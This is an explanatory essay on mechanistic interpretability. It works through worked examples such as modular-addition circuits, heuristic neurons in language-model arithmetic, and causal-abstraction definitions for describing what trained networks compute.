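# How to Describe What a Trained Neural Network Computes

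## What is known about a trained network and what is left to describe

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by repeated multiplication and addition. The input list may encode a photograph or a sentence, and the output list may encode a label or the probability of each possible next word. Programmers write the general form of the calculation and a training procedure that sets most of the numbers in it. This procedure automatically runs the network on examples, measures the error, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times, producing a specific calculation that nobody wrote.

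Anyone who has a trained network's file can read every number in it, change any of them and run the calculation again, but may still not know how the network does its task. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, while millions of numbers characterise the same network after training. Nobody they knew could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to those numbers. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine neuroscientists who could record and alter any neuron at will. Many authors have argued that these neuroscientists would still be far from explaining thought. Researchers already have that kind of access to artificial networks, limited only by the cost of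 computing.

### Weights, activations and the forward pass

A network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron holds a number called its activation. To compute a neuron's activation in the next layer, the program multiplies each activation in the current layer by a weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant called a bias. The activations change from one input to the next, but the weights and biases don't. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) defines a network as a sequence of functions, one per layer, each of which takes the previous layer's activations as its input. Running an input through the whole sequence is called a forward pass.

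Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer True only when both are 1. With the weights rounded to two decimals:

```
h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2
output = h1 + h2 − 1.8      (above 0 means True)
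```

On the input (0, 1) the middle layer takes the values −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is −1.2, so the answer is False. On (1, 1) the middle layer takes the values 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is 0.08, so the answer is True. The outputs for the other two inputs are −0.52 and −1.8, so both answers are False.

Most networks also apply a simple non-linear function after each layer. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Without a non-linear function, a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer can.

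Seven numbers (six weights and a bias) determine what the little network does on every possible input, including odd ones like (0.5, 3). The same holds for a network with billions of weights. A language model may pick its next word at random, but the weights fix the probability of each word. Anyone can obtain a network's outputs by running it. Researchers still lack a description that is shorter than the weights, or that explains why the outputs come out as they do, or that lets a person predict them without running anything.

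Such a description may not always exist. Lillicrap and Kording argue that, at least for now, understanding requires a compact description, and they compare two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody knows a compact way to evaluate a position in Go. They suspect that networks trained on the visual world resemble Go, because the world contains so many details that no rule summarises. By their account, researchers could not readily compress networks for ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions. This gives some reason to doubt that a large network can have a short and complete description. It gives much less reason to doubt that a single behaviour can be described briefly, and most of the work on describing networks has aimed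 at single behaviours.

### One function, several ways to compute it

A mathematical function pairs each input with an output but does not specify the steps between them. Two descriptions of a network can therefore give the same output for every input but differ in the steps they describe.

Two procedures can produce the same outputs through different steps. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. One version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until one of them reaches zero. The other replaces each run of subtractions of the same number with one operation, taking the remainder after division. For 48 and 18, the subtraction version takes five steps, which give 30, 12, 6, 6 and 0. The remainder version takes three, which give 12, 6 and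 0. Both versions return 6, and they agree on every other pair of positive whole numbers. A table of inputs and outputs therefore cannot distinguish them, but their intermediate steps can, because 30 appears in the subtraction version and need not appear in the other.

Seiller argues that any program that carries out the subtraction procedure also carries out the remainder procedure. A program that carries out the remainder procedure might compute its remainders by repeated subtraction, but it need not. The subtraction procedure is therefore a more detailed version of the remainder procedure, and the question of how a system computes something can have several correct answers at different levels of detail.

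Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, relate the same gap to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal causal mechanisms. Many algorithms can solve a given task, so success at the task does not show which one a network uses. They also warn against ignoring behaviour altogether, because mistakes on edge cases and the way performance breaks down can be characteristic of a particular algorithm.

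### Marr's three levels

Cognitive scientists usually describe what a system computes using three levels introduced by the neuroscientist David Marr. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) restates these levels for neural networks. The computational level describes the task, which is to produce certain outputs from certain inputs. The algorithmic level describes the procedure and how the system represents its inputs and outputs. The implementation level describes how the procedure and representations are realised in a physical or software medium. For Euclid's method, finding the greatest common divisor belongs to the computational level, the choice between subtraction and remainders to the algorithmic level, and the chip or pencil to the implementation level.

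For a trained network, the outer two levels are easy to fill in, at least roughly. Davies and Khakzar argue that the middle one stays trivial unless somebody interprets the network. Without interpretation, one can only say that the activation vectors are the representations and the forward pass is the algorithm, which is true but almost uninformative. Two networks with the same layout, one trained to compare shapes and the other to sort sentences by mood, have the same equations with different numbers in them. The equations describe individual neurons, but they don't group neurons by the job they do together or show which differences between activations matter and which are noise.

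A comparison from *Causal Abstraction* (2023) illustrates the missing level. One can describe a computer as hardware that operates on bits of memory, or as a machine that runs assembly code, the low-level instructions of a program. The assembly description is fully precise even though it leaves out most of what the hardware does. An algorithmic description of a network would relate to its weights in much the same way. Engineers designed the computer to run assembly code and can look up the instructions, but for a trained network, someone has to find out whether any such code exists.

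Marr's scheme has critics. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the psychologists Newell and Anderson each wanted to separate the algorithm from the architecture that runs it, and that algorithm and implementation are hard to distinguish in neural networks. Algorithm and task can also be hard to distinguish. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), for example, places its "abstract algorithm" at Marr's computational level, which describes the task. I think most users of the scheme would agree that it is still useful as a reminder to ask which question an answer addresses.

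Behaviour that fits a system of symbolic rules may show only that the rules describe the task correctly, while the underlying mechanism approximates them by other means. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes this argument about human thought.

### The hierarchical equality task

A small task from psychology makes these distinctions easy to test. Given two pairs of items, the task is to decide whether both pairs have the same relation, which can be "same" or "different". The answer is True if the items match in both pairs, as in (A, A, B, B), or in neither, as in (A, B, C, D). It is False if they match in only one pair, as in (A, B, C, C).

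The psychologist David Premack introduced a notable version of the task in 1983, and researchers have since used it to test abstract thought because it requires recognising a relation between relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while other primates and pigeons have not. Some theorists held that the task requires a symbolic architecture and that neural networks could never generalise in the right way. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the task, representing each item as a random list of numbers. The network answered perfectly, even for items absent from its training. This result shows that a network can do the task, but not how it does it.

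The natural procedure decides whether the items in the first pair match, decides the same for the second pair, and then checks whether the two verdicts agree. Another procedure works out only the first verdict, then reaches the answer in a single step from that verdict and the two remaining items. Both procedures are correct on every input, but only the natural one produces a separate verdict on the second pair as an intermediate result.

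Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a network for the task with weights set by hand, for items coded as numbers:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)     h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)     h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)     g3 = ReLU(h1 + h2)
g2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)     g4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)

output = ReLU(g1 + g2 − 0.99·g3 − 0.99·g4)     (0 means True)
```

| Input | h1 to h4 | g1 to g4 | Output | Answer |
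|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | True |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | True |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | False |

Knowing the task makes it easy to see that h1 and h2 are both zero exactly when the first pair match, and that h3 and h4 are both zero exactly when the second pair match. Trained networks are rarely organized this neatly, because training tends to spread information over overlapping groups of neurons.

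### Candidate descriptions and four tests

Researchers have proposed several kinds of description for the missing level. An algorithm is a general procedure with specified intermediate steps, like the pair-by-pair comparison above. A collection of heuristics is a set of partial rules, each of which favours certain answers on certain inputs but can't solve the task alone. A causal model lists variables, a rule for the value of each, and the changes one may make to them. A description by weight components splits the weights into simpler pieces and specifies what each contributes. A probabilistic description treats the network's calculation as inference under uncertainty. A dynamical description represents the activations as a point moving through a space and characterises its path.

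Four tests help to judge any of these descriptions, and we can try them on the handmade network. One description of that network is the pair-by-pair procedure. Another is a procedure that counts the ones in the input and answers True when the count is even. The second gives the right answer on every input of zeros and ones.

Accuracy asks whether a description gives the network's actual outputs, mistakes included. On zeros and ones, both candidates pass.

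In the test of interventions, someone overrides an internal value in the middle of a run and observes what happens. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), setting h1 to 0 changes the output from 0.01 to 0, which flips the answer to True. The pair-by-pair procedure predicts this because the first pair now registers as a match, but counting does not predict it because the input still contains three ones. The first layer also could not hold a running count, since it has the same activations for (0, 0) as for (1, 1).

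Predictions on new inputs can separate the candidates without any tampering with the network. One such input is (0, 2, 1, 1), where 2 codes a third kind of item. Counting gives True, because there are two ones, but the network outputs 0.02, which means False, as the pair-by-pair procedure predicts. That procedure fails on (300, 0, 1, 0), however. Neither pair matches, so it predicts True, while the network outputs 1.01, which means False. With a weight of 0.99, the network agrees with the procedure only when the two differences are roughly similar in size.

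Simplicity is the hardest of the four to define. Lillicrap and Kording count rules for tic-tac-toe and parameters for image networks, and such measures need not rank descriptions in the same order. Simplicity also trades off against accuracy. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that follows the pair-by-pair procedure but gets one pair of items wrong. A description that includes this error would be more accurate, but the procedure alone might explain more and be a better guide to other cases.

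The full list of weights passes the first three tests perfectly but does badly on simplicity. A statement of the task alone is short, and accurate wherever the network succeeds, but it names no internal part to intervene on. Useful descriptions lie between these two, and researchers disagree about whether one of them must be the right one. Some speak of carving a network at its joints, as if it had one natural division into parts. Williams and colleagues disagree. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect different purposes to favour different divisions.

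## Describing a network as an algorithm

Researchers who describe a network as carrying out an algorithm claim that it computes particular intermediate quantities, that some of these must come before others, and that the steps work over a certain range of inputs. This is a stronger claim than saying that the network's answers are right. In the remainder version of Euclid's method, the intermediate quantities are the remainders, each remainder depends on the two numbers before it, and the inputs can be any pair of positive whole numbers.

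The description need not order every step. In the hierarchical equality task, the results for the two pairs can come in either order or at the same time, as long as both come before the final comparison. The description should state its range because it can fit a network well inside that range and badly outside it, as the pair-by-pair procedure did with the handmade network.

Nobody has turned these commitments into a definition that everyone accepts. In the 1930s Alan Turing and others worked out which functions a mechanical procedure can compute, but their work doesn't settle what makes two procedures different. The logician Yiannis Moschovakis proposed in *What Is an Algorithm?* (2001) that an algorithm is a system of equations that define one another recursively, and that programs and machines only implement it. Yuri Gurevich modelled an algorithm as a set of rules for changing an abstract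 state, at whatever level of detail suits the case. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argued in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (2009) that an algorithm can't be defined as what its different programs have in common, because there is no suitable standard for deciding when two programs express the same algorithm. Claims about networks therefore have to rest on the particular steps that researchers name, and on how well the network's internal values match them.

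### Modular addition on a clock face

The best-studied case is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. On a clock, where p = 12, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do modular addition with p = 113. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain attention layers, which move information between positions in the input, and MLP layers, which are ordinary layers of neurons. The training set held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got those pairs right but still got the others wrong. After around 10,000 passes through the training set, it got nearly all the others right too, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

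Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network converts numbers to angles. It places each number n on a circle at the angle 2πkn/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency, by storing the cosine and sine of that angle. It then adds the angles for a and b using standard trigonometric identities, and compares the total with the angle for each possible answer c. Writing θ for 2πk/p, the steps are:

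```
cos θ(a+b)   = cos θa · cos θb − sin θa · sin θb
sin θ(a+b)   = sin θa · cos θb + cos θa · sin θb
cos θ(a+b−c) = cos θ(a+b) · cos θc + sin θ(a+b) · sin θc
```

The last quantity reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which is to say when c is the right answer. The network adds it up over several frequencies to get a score for each c, and answers with the c that scores highest:

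```
score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)
```

A small example shows why this works. With p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8 and the right answer is 8 mod 7, which is 1. The example uses the frequencies 1, 2 and 3.

| c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
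| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

Every wrong answer scores −0.5. For any wrong c, the cosines for k = 0 to 6 are the x-coordinates of seven evenly spaced points on the unit circle, so they add up to zero. The term for k = 0 is 1, and the terms for k = 4, 5 and 6 equal those for k = 3, 2 and 1, so 1 plus twice the score is zero. This holds for any a and b, so the procedure is right for every pair.

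One frequency would be enough if the network computed with perfect precision. But with p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its two neighbours about 0.998, so a little noise could push a neighbour's score above the right answer's. Extra frequencies widen the gap because the waves all peak only at the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five of the 56 available frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each with its own weight in the sum.

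Several kinds of evidence support the description. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency could mostly reproduce the activations. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values did not change accuracy. The researchers also used ablation, which means removing part of a network's computation to see what happens. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores significantly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions in the MLP activations that carry the sines and cosines of a + b, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

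Evidence for an algorithm inside a trained network is rarely better than this, although the fit is not exact. The weighted sum of cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Replacing the real scores with this sum cuts the loss to about a fifth of its original value, so the formula does the task better than the network. It describes a slightly cleaned-up version of the network, and predicting the network's small errors would require explaining the remaining 5%.

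*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in a different kind of network, a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The model was trained on modular addition with pictures in place of numbers. The detailed analysis covers the simplest setting, in which each number has one picture.

### The pizza procedure

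The clock procedure multiplies quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, which attention layers make easy. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when attention can't help with this multiplication. They trained one ordinary transformer with p = 59 and another whose attention they held constant, so that it could only add the two inputs before the neurons acted on them. Both represented the numbers as points on circles, but the ordinary transformer used the clock procedure and the one with constant attention used a different one.

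Its procedure starts by averaging the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one straight line through the centre. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest, as if finding which pair of opposite pizza slices it had landed in. Neurons can do this with absolute values, which ReLU supplies cheaply, and no multiplication is necessary. The score that results is the clock's with an extra factor for each frequency:

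```
pizza score(c) = sum over k of |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)
```

The factor is the distance from the midpoint to the centre. It shrinks towards zero as the two points approach opposite sides of the circle. Near the centre, midpoints for different sums are close together and hard to tell apart.

In the example with p = 7, both procedures answer 1 for 3 + 5 and for 4 + 4. The clock gives that answer a score of 3 both times. The pizza also gives it 3 for 4 + 4, where the two points coincide, but for 3 + 5 the factors are 0.62, 0.22 and 0.90, and the score falls to 1.75. The best wrong answer then scores 0.22, so the pizza is still right, but by a smaller margin. A person could tell which procedure was running from the scores, but not from the chosen answers alone.

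Zhong and colleagues used this difference as a test. In the network with constant attention, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on a − b. When they reduced its number codes to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. They also measured how the scores respond to small changes in each input. These responses are the same for a and b in the pizza algorithm but generally differ in the clock algorithm. On a scale where 100% means identical responses, the figure was 99% for the network with constant attention and 33% for the ordinary transformer.

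With only one circle left, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy dropped to zero for some values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. Circles with different frequencies fail for different values of a − b, so combining several unreliable copies of the procedure gives a reliable result.

### One template behind the variants

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are both versions of one "abstract algorithm", their term for a strategy that specifies the steps but not their low-level execution. Their example is breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of connected points. It visits all the neighbours of a point before it visits the neighbours' neighbours, and a programmer can store the points waiting to be visited in a linked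 list or a queue.

The template comes from the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose an unknown number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each remainder picks out a group of candidates, and the answer is the number that belongs to every group.

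A neuron whose activation rises and falls in a wave can pick out such a group. With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 has the same height at any two numbers that leave the same remainder on division by 6, so a neuron that is active only near the peaks responds to an exact group. With a modulus of 67, which is prime, no such exact groups exist, but the wave still has similar heights at numbers about six apart. The neuron therefore responds to a group of numbers with similar wave heights, which the paper calls an approximate coset. The network adds up the contributions of neurons with different frequencies to find the answer that lies in all the active groups, whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

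The template also gives an estimate of how many frequencies a network needs. If the frequencies are random, m of them suffice when

```
m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)
```

where n is the modulus, ρ is the probability of success and δ·m is the required lead of the right answer over every wrong one. For n = 113, an even chance of success and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. For n = 10,000 it is 7.5, and eight are enough. The requirement grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number of frequencies in trained networks grew in the same way.

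McCracken and colleagues checked networks of one to four layers, with and without attention. In most settings, replacing the neurons with fitted waves preserved perfect accuracy, although the deeper transformers also needed waves in a + b after the first layer. Networks with a modulus of 66 tended to use frequencies that give exact groups, as expected if they approximate the theorem's method. However, networks with one hidden layer and no trainable number codes used about n/2 frequencies, far more than the template requires, and the paper leaves open why an extra layer or trainable codes should reduce this number.

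We could count one algorithm here or two, as with the subtraction and remainder versions of Euclid's method. The template covers more networks, but it doesn't specify whether a score should depend on a − b. Predicting those scores, or finding which inputs bring the network closest to a mistake, requires the finer description, while the template is better for learning what carries over from one architecture to another.

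### Looking in the wrong coordinates

According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), networks that learn modular multiplication also use a tidy procedure. Researchers had earlier broken the networks' internal values into the waves that explain addition and found nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier method. The paper attributes that result to the choice of waves. With waves suited to multiplication, the number codes involve only a few frequencies, as they do for addition, and the neurons sort cleanly by frequency.

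The network turns multiplication modulo p into addition by replacing each number with its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number modulo p. With p = 7 and base 3, the logarithm of 4 is 4, because 3⁴ = 81 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7, and the logarithm of 5 is 5. These logarithms add up to 9, which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 6. Raising the base to that power gives 27, which leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7, as does 4 × 5 = 20. Once the numbers are arranged around the circle in order of their logarithms, the network can multiply them with the clock algorithm for addition.

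The researchers made this discovery by changing how they plotted the network's values, without changing the network itself. Failing to find a compact procedure is therefore weak evidence that the network has none.

### Building the algorithm in first

All these studies start from a trained network and search for its algorithm. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) start from an algorithm and work toward a trained network, using the task of classifying photographs of textures. They distinguish generic algorithmic descriptions, which apply to every network with a given layout, whatever its weights, from specific ones, which depend on the weights and are the kind the missing level requires.

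Their algorithm is the scattering transform, which summarises a texture with statistics that hardly depend on position in the image. It slides small wave-like patterns called wavelets, each with its own scale and orientation, over the image and records how strongly each one responds at each place, discarding the exact phase. It then applies coarser wavelets to the result and averages over space. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights called filters over an image, so it can compute this transform exactly if its filters are wavelets. The researchers set the weights of such a network by hand to do this, added a simple classifier at the end, and then trained the whole network on real images. An optional penalty kept the weights near their starting values during training.

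Zhang and colleagues examined the filters to test whether the trained network still carries out the algorithm. A wavelet must average to zero, and the typical filter in their network stayed much closer to that than the filters of a network that started from random weights. They then matched each filter to the most similar Morlet wavelet, the kind their network had started with, and measured the remaining difference. Among filters that had changed by the same amount in training, those that started as wavelets ended up much closer to the Morlet family. With the strongest penalty, the scales and orientations of the best-fitting wavelets barely shifted.

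These results support the modest claim in the paper's abstract that the trained network "roughly retains the interpretation" of the initial one. However, the initial algorithm does not explain all of the trained network's accuracy. On a set of 47 kinds of texture, with all the training data, the unmodified scattering transform and its classifier got 35.4% of test images right. The trained network got 40.8% with the strongest penalty and 43.3% with none. The extra five to eight points come from the changes that training made to the algorithm. Training can also mix information between channels that the transform keeps separate, which is hard to detect from the shapes of individual filters. The test would be stronger if it also compared intermediate values on particular images, as the work on modular addition did.

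### Heuristics in language-model arithmetic

The networks described so far were small, and researchers trained each one on a single task. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied general language models that had learned arithmetic from ordinary text: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were bare arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", using any of the four basic operations. For Llama3-8B, the main model, all the numbers were between 0 and 1,000, because the model processes each of these as a single symbol.

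The researchers first looked for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that produces the behaviour. They ran the model on one sum while replacing a single component's activations with those from another sum (an interchange intervention), and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, copy the numbers and the operation to the final position in the prompt. The MLP layers in the second half of the model then build up the answer there. To test this circuit, the researchers froze every component outside it at that component's average activation and measured the relative score of the correct answer. On a scale where 0 is the model with every component frozen and 1 is the intact model, the circuit averaged 0.96, counting only sums that the model gets right.

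In those MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for a high score on the same measure. Many of these neurons follow a rule that a person can recognise. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. Neurons that respond to just one of the two numbers often pass information to later layers, while those that respond to the combination tend to raise the scores of possible answers directly. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. It counted a match when the prompts that activated a neuron most strongly overlapped enough with the prompts that fit the rule.

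None of these rules can subtract on its own, but several together can. Suppose one rule adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 145 to 165, and a third to every number that ends in 8. Only 158, the answer to 226 − 68, gets three points. The first rule matches a real neuron in Llama3-8B, and the other two are made up. Nikankin and colleagues call the real mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

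Two ablations tested whether the rules produce the model's answers. In the first, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type and compared sums that fit the rule with sums that don't. Accuracy on the fitting sums fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and it fell less on the others. A fall of that size would be expected if each sum uses several types of rule at once. In the second, they took one sum at a time and switched off neurons whose rules applied to it. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. They also tested saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in training. Switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied reduced accuracy almost to zero at every point they examined, so the rules do not seem to have replaced an earlier method.

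The sums a model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than the others, which is evidence against the guess that models fail because too few rules apply. But the neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer on those sums. This small difference fits a mechanism that adds up many imperfect contributions, though it isn't enough to predict which sums a model will get wrong.

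Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in a larger system, the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, while a parallel path determines that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. The parts for last digits act like entries in a lookup table, and the same entry was active in quite different texts, such as journal citations in which the volume number helps to fix the year. The researchers traced these paths in a simplified replacement for the model and checked them with interventions on the model itself. When they asked the model how it got 95, it described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school, so a model's account of its own method is evidently a poor guide to its mechanism.

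### Whether a sum of heuristics is an algorithm

A bag of heuristics is an algorithm in the trivial sense that someone could write it as a program that evaluates every rule, adds the scores and chooses the highest. Every network has an algorithm in this sense, namely its forward pass. Nikankin and colleagues use "robust" algorithm to mean something more demanding, such as the column addition that children learn. A reasonable version of this requirement is that the procedure should be compact, meaning that its description stays short as the number of inputs it covers grows, and general, meaning that it works throughout its stated range.

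Lack of order doesn't distinguish the bag from an algorithm, because the clock's score is also an unordered sum. A single pizza circle is so unreliable on its own that it could pass for a heuristic. The Anthropic paths even resemble the template from the Chinese remainder theorem, since the answer lies where the candidates near 92 overlap with the numbers ending in 5. Modular addition differs because one formula generates all the contributions from different values of k, and a short proof shows why they add up correctly for every pair. Nobody has found such a formula for the neurons in Llama3-8B. The known description is a list of types with thousands of neurons sorted under them, and the only reason to expect the list to give the right answer is that it did so on the sums people tried.

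The practical difference lies in what each description predicts for operands that were absent from training.

| Description | Unseen pair of familiar size | Larger numbers | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of memorised sums | No better than chance | No better than chance | Unrelated to the answer |
| Bag of heuristics | Usually right where enough accurate rules overlap | Worse as fewer rules apply | Close in size, or right in the last digit |
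| Compact and general algorithm | Right | Right, if the range includes them | Traceable to one faulty step, such as a missed carry |

For modular addition, the first two columns of predictions are easy to check. Early in training, the network of Nanda and colleagues behaved like a lookup table and got the training pairs right and the others wrong. Later it got nearly all the pairs it had never seen right. The network can only take the numbers 0 to 112 as inputs, so "general" here means general over 12,769 pairs.

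The evidence on language models is less complete. Llama3-8B makes mistakes on sums of three-digit numbers, which counts against a compact, general algorithm, since column addition done correctly would make none. But Nikankin and colleagues did not separate sums that appeared in the training data from sums that did not, and they tested Llama3-8B only on numbers below 1,000, where a large enough bag of heuristics could in principle be perfect. They also point out that column addition works digit by digit, while their models process each number as a single symbol. A model that processes single digits might have learned something closer to column addition. All five language models discussed here date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are not a reliable guide to how the much stronger models of 2026 add.

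A later analysis might still show that many of the separate rules follow from a shorter one. In modular multiplication, a compact procedure stayed hidden until somebody used the right coordinates. Nikankin and colleagues chose their types of rule by eye, and they acknowledge that this imposes human categories on the models. Other researchers have found periodic features, like those of the clock, in language models given extra training on arithmetic, and Nikankin and colleagues regard these as one part of a larger mechanism. For now, the bag of heuristics is the better-supported description of these models. "Without algorithms" is a fair title in the demanding sense of "algorithm", if it is taken to mean that nobody has found a compact procedure in them.

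## Describing a network as a causal model

Researchers tested the clock procedure and the bag of heuristics by changing a network's internal values and judging whether the results fitted the description. Because algorithms have no agreed definition, there is no general rule for what those results should be. Causal models have an exact definition, along with an exact condition for when a simple description is true of a complicated network. That condition covers changing the network's internal values as well as running it normally.

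### Variables, mechanisms and hard interventions

A causal model consists of a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a mechanism for each variable. The mechanism is a rule that fixes the variable's value from the values of other variables, its parents. Geiger, Harding and Icard write the pair-by-pair procedure for the hierarchical equality task as a causal model with seven variables. The items are zeros and ones, and for the last three variables 1 means "yes":

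```
A1, A2, A3, A4 = 0            (the four items)
B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, else 0     (does the first pair match?)
B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, else 0     (does the second pair match?)
C  = 1 if B1 = B2, else 0     (is the answer True?)
```

The items have no parents, so their mechanisms are constants, and feeding in a different input means overriding those constants. The mechanisms also determine which variables depend on which. A4 is a parent of B2 because changing A4 while holding everything else fixed can change B2. If the dependencies contain no loops, we can run the model by computing the items first, then B1 and B2, then C.

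A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of one or more variables with constants and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the model gives B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0. Fixing B2 at 1 changes C to 1 but leaves A3 at 0 and A4 at 1. Observing B2 = 1 in an ordinary run would instead show that the items in the second pair match. After the intervention, B2 no longer depends on those items, so its value gives no information about them.

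*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that any program or algorithm can be described as a causal model. For a Turing machine, the variables can be the cells of the tape, and an intervention fixes the symbol in a cell so that the machine can't rewrite it. For the remainder version of Euclid's method, the variables are the successive remainders. Starting from 48 and 18, the first remainder is 12 and the method returns 6. If someone changes that remainder to 9, the next division, 18 by 9, leaves no remainder, and the method returns 9. The subtraction version has an extra variable, normally 30 (48 minus 18), and intervening on it has no counterpart in the remainder version. Two procedures with identical outputs can therefore be different causal models.

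### A network is already a causal model

The handmade equality network has thirteen variables: four inputs, the neurons h1 to h4 and g1 to g4, and the output. The mechanism for each neuron is its weighted sum followed by ReLU. Running this causal model is the same as running a forward pass, and a hard intervention is the same as overriding an activation. The same is true of a language model, but with an enormous number of variables.

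A network's own equations are a causal model of it, so the claim that some causal model describes the network is substantive only if that model is much simpler than the equations. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023) gives two reasons to want a simpler model. A person can hold all of a small model in mind at once, and each of its variables can stand for something a person understands, such as whether two items match.

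Someone could easily invent a simple causal model for any network that does a familiar task, and the model might have no connection to what happens inside the network. The difficult part is specifying when the model is true of the network.

### The condition for agreement between two models

Call the network's own causal model L, for low-level, and the simple one H, for high-level. Comparing them takes two translations. One, written τ, turns a complete set of values for L's variables into a complete set of values for H's variables. The other, written ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if

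```
τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))     for every intervention i that ω translates
```

L_i is the network after the intervention i, and Run gives the resulting value of every variable. The left side is the result of intervening on the network, running it and translating the outcome. The right side is the result of translating the intervention, performing it on the simple model and running that model. The two sides must always be equal. Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017, and Geiger, Harding and Icard use a more general version.

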